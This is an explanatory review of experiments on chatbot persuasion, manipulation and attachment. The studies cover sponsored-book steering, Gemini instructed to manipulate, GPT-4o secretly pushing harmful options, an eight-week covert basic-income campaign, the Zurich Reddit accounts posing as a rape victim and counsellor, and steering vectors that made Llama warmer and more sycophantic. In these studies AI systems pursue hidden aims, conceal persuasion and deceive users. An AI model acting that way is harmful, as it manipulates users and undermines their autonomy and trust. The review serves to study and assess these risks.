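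The canvassers had to type their messages, which suits a chatbot, and could not paste in prepared text. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, coached elite debaters were as persuasive on political issues as an AI limited to human writing speed and length. The researchers did not test donations with an AI limited in this way, so it is unclear how much of Claude's lead came from writing more. A canvasser might also do better face to face.

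The effect was no longer detectable about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave participants another £1. Neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave clearly more than the control group. In the paper's other experiments, the AI's effect on political views also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how people split the money. Their partners were advisers, whereas Claude was instructed to bring in donations, which may explain the different results.

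### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly marked one in five of the books it showed them as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

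Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The detection score in the table is the share of the books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
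| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference unless the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. The five models they tested responded to that instruction in much the same way.

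The warning and labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers tested the labelled version three weeks after the unlabelled one, on a separate group of recruits, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. Labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

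That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a sponsored book can be a good choice. But the label did not show how the chatbot had treated the other books. The chatbot wrote about 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others, and often attached warnings or reservations to the alternatives. Outright false claims were rare. Shoppers were also more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot criticised the alternatives more. The researchers did not randomise these tactics, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests why a label might not be enough. A shopper can discount praise for a sponsored book more easily than notice what the chatbot left out about another one.

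The chatbot that had to hide its aim was less persuasive because it personalised its recommendations less and described the other books more fully. Only 14.6 percent of its users reported any bias, but its users as a whole chose sponsored books much more often than people who used the neutral chatbot.

Salvi and colleagues then offered participants $1 in place of their book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no clear difference between the versions. The researchers take this as a sign that participants were convinced, because people who had only given in to the chatbot should have been quick to take the money. But the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and most participants preferred a dollar. Many may not have cared much which book they got, which would have made them easier to steer.

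Participants who used a chatbot enjoyed shopping more than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that their book suited them. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The share fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, so they seem to have learned something from the explanation afterwards that they had not learned from the labels.

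### A chatbot with instructions to manipulate

In the experiments so far, the chatbot mostly had a goal and some freedom over how to reach it. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether instructions to use manipulative tactics would make a chatbot more effective. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants had one of three experiences:

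- **Instructions to manipulate.** Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics to reach it.
- **A hidden goal only.** The same model had the goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people or make up information.
- **Cards.** Participants turned over cards with arguments for one side and did not talk to a chatbot.

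The cards were one-sided too, so the experiments measure what the chatbot added to a biased set of arguments, not its whole effect.

People who discussed a policy could sign a petition and donate up to $3 of their bonus (£3 in the UK). In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to invest a small real bonus in the same way. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations behind the petitions, and told participants so afterwards.

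The researchers counted how often people became more certain of a view that matched the chatbot's goal, and how often they switched to that view from the opposite one.

| Subject | Beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots changed beliefs more often than the cards did, by about the same amount | More people were willing to sign a petition; no clear difference in donations |
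| Finance | Both chatbots changed beliefs more often than the cards did; the one told to manipulate was better at strengthening existing views | More people invested their bonus; no clear difference in requests for a financial adviser |
| Health | The chatbot told to manipulate made more people switch; the one with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer views than the cards did | No clear difference |

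The chatbots had their strongest effects in finance. This may be partly because the conversation helped people understand the funds, which would be a benefit, not a sign of manipulation. On health, the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health topics may have limited it.

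Results also differed by country, mainly between India and the other two, the US and UK. Indian participants were more likely to take the actions on policy and health, even though fewer of them became more certain of their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate. But these tests combined the conditions instead of comparing the chatbot with the cards within each country. People in India may have been more willing to sign and donate regardless of what they had read, so the tests don't show that chatbots have more influence there.

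### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The chatbot told to manipulate used at least one in 30.3 percent of its replies. The chatbot given only a hidden goal did so in 8.8 percent, without being told to. Yet the two were about equally good at changing people's views on policy.

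Some tactics may put people off. Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or made participants doubt the world around them. A combined count of these tactics could therefore predict very little. The chatbot also used ordinary arguments for the same side, which may have accounted for most of the persuasion. This would fit the conspiracy experiments, in which a chatbot that relied on emotional appeals did much worse than one that used evidence.

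The chatbot may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make these tactics look counterproductive even if they helped a little. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the individual tactics. They also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

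Developers therefore can't predict how many people a chatbot will sway just by counting its manipulative phrases before release. The count is still worth having, because pressuring someone with guilt is objectionable even when it fails.

An earlier experiment also found that a hidden goal mattered more than a list of tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems. Some chose products such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle situations such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation with GPT-4o.

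One version of the chatbot tried to help people. Another secretly tried to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation strategies. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option, including from one harmful option to another.

| Chatbot | Financial choices | Emotional choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
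| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The list made no detectable difference to these choices, but with about 40 people in each group, Sabour and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. The helpful chatbot led people to the best financial option in 31.7 percent of cases, compared with about 5 percent for the two manipulative ones.

Most participants still described the manipulative chatbots as helpful. Of those who discussed purchases with one, between 13 and 29 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. But participants were choosing on behalf of an imaginary person and their choices had no consequences, so they had little reason to be suspicious or think hard about the subscription fees.

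### What researchers are not allowed to test

Ethics rules largely explain why these experiments involve small bonuses and made-up friends. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers cannot justify causing real harm to participants, and cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of American research ethics. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment in which a chatbot tries to talk people out of their savings or turn them against their families. Researchers also have to reveal any deception afterwards, usually straight away, so they cannot study what happens when someone believes bad advice for a year.

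The same rules keep out some of the people who may be most at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness, because the study might have distressed them. Their results therefore can't show how a manipulative chatbot would affect someone with severe depression. If such people are easier to influence or have more to lose, the experiments understate the danger to them. The experiments may also understate what a company could achieve, because Salvi and colleagues chose their sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser could promote the products each user was most likely to want.

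Other features of these studies probably make chatbots look more powerful than they would be in ordinary life. People think harder about a pension than about a £1 bonus. Outside a study they can also look things up, but Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window, and Salvi and colleagues asked theirs not to search the web for information about the books. Participants may also have trusted a chatbot more because they met it in a research study.

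These biases don't cancel out. The experiments probably overstate how often a chatbot could change a typical user's important decisions, but they provide little evidence about how badly it could hurt the most vulnerable users.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if chatbots were as persuasive in the real world as they are in studies, there should be signs of it by now, because any campaign or intelligence agency can use them. This is a reasonable challenge to claims about mass political persuasion, since many people are looking for it. The lack of signs is less reassuring about shopping, where most customers would probably not notice a chatbot's hidden aim and so would not complain.

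## Field experiments: persuasion during ordinary use

Signs of mass persuasion may be hard to find because people rarely have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot unless a researcher pays them to. Velez and colleagues tested this idea most directly in their basic income experiment. They built a chatbot, gave thousands of voters a month to get used to it, and then had it covertly argue against some users' views for eight weeks. Those users' opinions moved about a tenth as far as those of people who had one openly persuasive conversation.

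### How the eight-week experiment worked

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, participants earned money for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

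In August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** A hidden instruction had the chatbot argue against the user's existing view of basic income.
- **Ordinary chatbot (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **One overt conversation (632 people).** These people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

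The hidden instruction allowed only one or two sentences about basic income at a time, and only where a related subject had already come up. A second AI model checked whether each mention fitted naturally. If a mention in the last paragraph of a reply seemed forced, the software cut that paragraph.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and conversations about many everyday subjects can lead to it. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy. A non-profit chaired by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

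### How often the message got through

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the argument. After five weeks, only a third had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. For all three groups, they then added an economic news story to the chatbot's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had had such a conversation. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

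Over the whole period, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's 92,308 conversations, or roughly two per person. Some of these mentions were too hedged to count as persuasion. By a stricter count, people had an average of only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The chatbot had more difficulty working in arguments against basic income, and often conceded the policy's benefits before raising doubts.

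### What changed

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect is about as large as the effect of a campaign advert on how favourably people see a candidate. It was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test for movement in the chatbot's direction. The true effect on the vote could be zero, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

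Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no sign that one was building up. They included only one question about basic income, compared with three in the final survey, so they were less likely to detect a small change. Still, they don't support the fear that a chatbot could slowly overcome users' resistance by repeating a message.

### Why the effect was so small

Part of the explanation is that many people never received the argument. Assignment to the covert group raised the chance of receiving it by 51 percentage points. If the covert argument had worked as well as the overt conversation, the average effect would have been:

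0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD

The actual effect was about a fifth of that. Among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, far below 0.36. Rare openings therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and something else reduced it by another factor of five.

The most obvious explanation for the smaller covert effect is that the arguments were brief. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about household budgets gives someone little reason to reconsider, whereas in the overt conversations the chatbot could supply evidence and answer objections. Some of the covert effect may also have faded before it was measured, because people might have seen the argument weeks before the final survey. The overt effect was measured straight after the conversation. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated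 effect of receiving it was 0.14 SD, twice the overall covert figure. However, these people were not a random group, and the effect was still only about two-fifths of the overt one.

More exposure did not increase persuasion either. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the chatbot would get to bring up basic income. The third of users with the most predicted chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who often discuss jobs and money may already have thought more about basic income. A better test would randomise how often the chatbot raised the subject.

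A hidden instruction can work when the topic is certain to come up. In the earlier test on social media, the researchers paid people to discuss the subject. The favourable chatbot, which was also following a hidden instruction, moved opinions by 0.168 SD. By nine weeks the effect had shrunk to about 0.03 SD and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers did not preregister this test, but its result makes it unlikely that the main effect was so small simply because the models were poor persuaders.

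### What users noticed

At the end, the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher than the ordinary group did on trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD higher on feeling biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. These differences are little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so most of the covert group probably noticed nothing.

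Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion would hurt a company commercially because some users would leave. Their participants did not use or trust the chatbot detectably less. But they earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to keep using it that ordinary users wouldn't have.

More overt persuasion would probably annoy users more. The researchers took 437 opening messages from real conversations in which the covert chatbot had mentioned basic income, and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A reward model that predicts users' preferences scored the covert reply higher in 67 percent of cases, and in 80 percent of those where the overt reply also mentioned basic income. A company therefore faces a trade-off, because the long arguments that change minds are also the ones users are most likely to notice and dislike.

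### What a determined company could do differently

The experiment may underestimate how persuasive a company could make a chatbot. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did no post-training to make the models more persuasive. They also did not bias the chatbot's sources, which would have let it favour one side without stating an opinion. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and they knew the study might show them persuasive information, which could have put them on guard.

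Other features of the study made persuasion easier than usual. Velez and colleagues paid users to keep talking, and steered them towards economic subjects after seeing how rarely the argument came up. They also picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues and in prominent elections.

It is hard to know whether the sample makes the measured effect too large or too small. Fewer than one in a thousand invitees enrolled, and those who answered the final survey were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general. The initial effect was so small that the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

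### How often people bring up politics

A company that wanted to avoid suspicion could wait for users to raise politics themselves. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75 percent of a September sample of 250,000 US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined, but only 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, about 0.7 percent of conversations were about the midterms.

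These shares rise sharply around elections. On Election Day, about 10 percent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* puts election-related activity at just over 1 percent in the weeks before the 2024 vote. That earlier figure covers all of Anthropic's products over several weeks, so the growth is probably smaller than it looks.

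Most people who discussed politics with Claude wanted information. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May 2026, found that only 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Few voters know much about these contests, so a chatbot's answer may have the most influence there.

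A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of people. In the basic income experiment, the argument came up in 3.4 percent of conversations but reached 60 percent of users over eight weeks. If someone has 200 conversations with Claude during a campaign and only one is about the election, that is 0.5 percent of their conversations, but a biased answer could still reach them. The published figures don't show how many people ever ask about elections. They also cover only Claude, whose most common uses in the US are work and schoolwork, and people may use other chatbots for other subjects.

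### What attention costs

A chatbot can argue with a million people for very little money, but somebody has to get their attention first, which Simon considers the main obstacle. This also limits the benefits, since people would have to start the conversation with a chatbot that could talk them out of conspiracy theories or help them quit smoking.

A campaign can calculate its cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of getting one person into a conversation by the chance that the conversation makes that person switch sides. If it costs $5 to get someone to talk and one person in ten switches sides, each persuaded voter costs $50. Making the chatbot cheaper to run would hardly reduce that figure.

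*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, uses simulations to estimate the real cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot. The published version, which Simon cites, puts it at $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. At those prices, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with chatbots, or 10,000 without them. This advantage assumes that the campaign can keep finding people who will talk to a chatbot at the same price. The researchers doubted that exposure could yet grow easily enough for chatbots to pose a substantial threat to democracy, but they warned that this could change.

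The calculation is less relevant to a company that already runs a popular chatbot, because it doesn't need to pay for its users' attention. It only needs to find chances to make its argument without driving them away. Velez and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to that case.

### Whether a small effect could decide an election

Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Free Systems makes a similar point about the small share of conversations that concern politics. Facebook executives used to stress that political content was only about 6 percent of what users saw, but many people thought a product with billions of users could still influence elections through that small share.

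Suppose 40 percent of voters use one company's chatbot, half of those users oppose the candidate the company favours, and one in a hundred of these opponents switches sides. The candidate gains:

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

The other candidate loses the same amount, so the margin moves by 0.4 points. That would be enough to reverse a very close result.

The assumption that one voter in a hundred would shift is the weak point. It matches the estimated vote shift on basic income, but the true shift there could be zero, and a voter who has heard about two candidates for months should be harder to persuade. A company would also have to continue the effort for weeks without an employee, journalist or outside tester exposing it. Covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so testers could send the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. A covert effort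 could plausibly tip a very close race, but there is no evidence that it could reliably overcome a lead of several points.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI models write comments there between November 2024 and March 2025, without telling users or moderators.

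*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short summary of preliminary results, describes three versions of the software. The generic version used only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. The third imitated comments that had previously earned deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The chosen reply usually went up after about 15 minutes, so that its speed would not reveal that it was written by AI.

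The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but more than half of these later disappeared from the forum, which left 478 for the analysis.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% |
| Generic AI | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The researchers claimed that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. They also reported that no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

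The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. The figure for people covers every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual users who had often earned deltas, and the personalised version still outscored 98 percent of them. But a delta is a public gesture on a forum that values open-mindedness, and nobody checked whether the poster still held the new view a week later.

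The AI accounts also falsely claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The invented experience may have persuaded people who would have dismissed the same argument from an AI. The summary doesn't compare these comments with the rest, so the effect of the false identities is unknown.

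The comparison between the AI versions is more reliable because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. The personalised and generic versions did about equally well, which fits the small benefits of personalisation in the larger survey experiments. Copying successful comments didn't help, just as imitating persuasive conversations hadn't helped Hackenburg and colleagues' models.

The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in April 2025. The Decoder reported that the accounts had posted 1,783 comments by then. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study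 impossible.

The moderators asked the university to block publication. It formally warned the lead researcher but refused, saying that the findings were important and the risks minimal. 404 Media then published more details in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers had also falsely stated, in the prompt for inferring users' characteristics, that the users had given informed consent. Reddit announced legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then decided not to publish because of how they had carried out the study, although nobody had shown its numbers to be wrong.

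As in Facebook's 2012 experiment, the users had not agreed to take part. But Facebook only hid real posts, while the Zurich accounts told strangers false stories about abuse and race. Velez and colleagues avoided both problems by asking for consent and warning participants that they might encounter persuasive information, without revealing the topic. The warning may have made people more guarded, but the researchers could survey them before and after and publish what they found.

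## Month-long trials of mood, loneliness and attachment

Velez and colleagues followed people for about three months, mainly to see whether one political opinion would change. Other researchers have had people talk to a chatbot every day for days or weeks and asked whether they grew attached to it and whether they became less lonely. In the largest of these trials, warmer chatbots made people more attached but had no detectable effect on their mental health.

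### A dial for relationship-seeking behaviour

That trial comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed a chatbot's internal calculations to vary how strongly it invites a personal bond. They did not rely on a system prompt because an instruction such as "be fairly warm" is imprecise, and users can undo it by asking for a different tone.

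A language model represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Researchers add it to the model's numbers at one layer to push its replies in a chosen direction:

steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the model, Llama 3.1 70B, more likely to give the first kind of reply and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector is added, and negative values subtract it. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At 1 it jokes, expresses emotion and may claim experiences it can't have had, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

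In a preliminary study with 297 people, chatbots seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the setting λ increased, with almost no loss of coherence. The setting was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its style halfway through a conversation, its score on a ten-point scale moved by less than 0.25 points, compared with about 4 points for models that had only a prompt.

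Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5. The main trial used a narrower range, but its warmer chatbots were probably also more sycophantic, and some of their effects may be due to that.

Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on the ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28, so it was somewhat warmer than Llama's default.

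### Four weeks of daily conversations

The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

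In a survey before the trial, 33 percent of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8 percent who did so weekly and 4 percent who did so daily. Most of them had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5 percent had used a product designed for companionship. The sample matched the UK census on age, gender and ethnicity, but participants all took part in online studies for money, so the country as a whole may use AI less.

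The table compares the warmer chatbots (λ above 0) with the colder ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
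| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +4.9 |

These differences would probably be smaller if the comparison were with an ordinary chatbot, because the researchers had made the colder ones deliberately distant.

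On most of these measures, including engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship, the effect of warmth peaked at a moderate setting of around 0.5 and was weaker at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Typical models of 2025 were not far below the peak, so a company might well make users more attached by making its chatbot slightly warmer.

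The advantage in engagement also shrank over time. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. It is tempting to conclude that people tired of warmth, but this is only half the explanation. Ratings of the warmer chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so over the 19 sessions after the first the gap closed by:

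(0.17 + 0.19) × 19 ≈ 7 points

Slightly more than half of that came from people coming to like the colder chatbots more. Developers who train on approval usually collect ratings of single conversations, where relationship-seeking chatbots have their greatest advantage, so they may make their chatbots warmer than users would prefer after a month.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to get more of it). The two normally go together, but an addicted gambler, for example, can feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less and less.

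Kirk and colleagues argue that something similar began to happen in their trial. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, asking people how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Warmer chatbots raised this rating by 6.04 points on average. The rating also rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with the warmer chatbots, even though people liked those chatbots less over time.

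People who discussed personal matters came to rely on the chatbot more than people who discussed policy, and that gap widened from 7 to 10 points over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by 7.5 points, a larger effect than that of warmth, but they found the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful.

To check attachment without relying on ratings, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down. Participants could then leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. But warmer chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than colder ones overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of the goodbyes may have been ordinary politeness.

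The researchers then sorted people by whether their liking and separation distress had gone up or down over the month. In 23 percent, liking fell while distress rose, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, one more will show this pattern. The estimate rises to one in 11 when personal conversations with a warmer chatbot are compared with policy debates with a colder one.

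One in 23 is about 4 percentage points. Combined with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25 percent of people with a warmer chatbot showed the pattern, compared with 21 percent of those with a colder one. So most people who showed it would probably have done so even with a chatbot built to avoid relationships. The main classification also counted only the direction of each change, so it could include someone who became very slightly sadder and very slightly less interested.

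The measure of wanting also has problems. Sadness at the end of something is closer to missing it than to craving it. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so the rise may reflect the approaching end of the trial more than steadily growing attachment. Some participants may also have been sorry to lose the income. These problems don't affect the average 6-point difference between warmer and colder chatbots, since both groups faced the same ending and earned the same pay.

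The trial is therefore good evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour increases attachment, and weaker evidence that wanting to use the chatbot separates from liking it. It does not show clinical dependence, which would mean that people kept using the chatbot although it was harming them. Participants could not choose to talk for five hours instead of ten minutes, and nobody measured whether they neglected work, sleep or friends. At most, the results are early signs of something that could become dependence in some users.

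### Whether people felt better

Warmer chatbots improved people's mood slightly, but the benefit faded over the month. Right after a conversation, people who had talked to a warmer chatbot felt about 2.5 points more positive than those who had talked to a colder one.

Warmer chatbots did not detectably improve mental health compared with colder ones. Before and after the trial, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into two scores. The difference between warmer and colder chatbots was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The interval for emotional health rules out a change as large as the 0.060 SD that people gained from leaving Facebook for six weeks.

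People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed policy. To see whether the personal conversations did harm or the policy ones did good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who'd had only one session. The personal group was no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy group was about 0.09 SD better off. The researchers suggest that the personal conversations were a missed opportunity more than a direct harm.

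That comparison is less reliable, because the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one trial or the other. The printed confidence interval for the 0.09, from 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The trial therefore provides strong evidence that a warm chatbot was no better for people than a cold one, but much weaker evidence about whether using either was better than using none.

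### Chatbots compared with word games and strangers

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which every group again used a chatbot. The researchers had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some effects of these conditions, but none is statistically significant in the current version.

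People who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use of it. These associations were small, and the researchers did not randomise how long people talked. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people may also have more time and reason to talk to a chatbot.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

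The trial was too small to show that Replika had no effect. By a standard formula, two groups of 78 and 77 people give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of:

2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.45 SD

Leaving Facebook had an effect less than a seventh of that size, so the trial could have missed an effect of Replika as large as Facebook's.

After the first and second weeks, the Replika group wanted company, support or someone to talk to more than the word-game group did, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the early difference as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questions didn't specify human company, so some participants may have been thinking of the chatbot.

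People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but they did not score differently on the separate questionnaire about social health. They may have given the chatbot credit because they liked it more.

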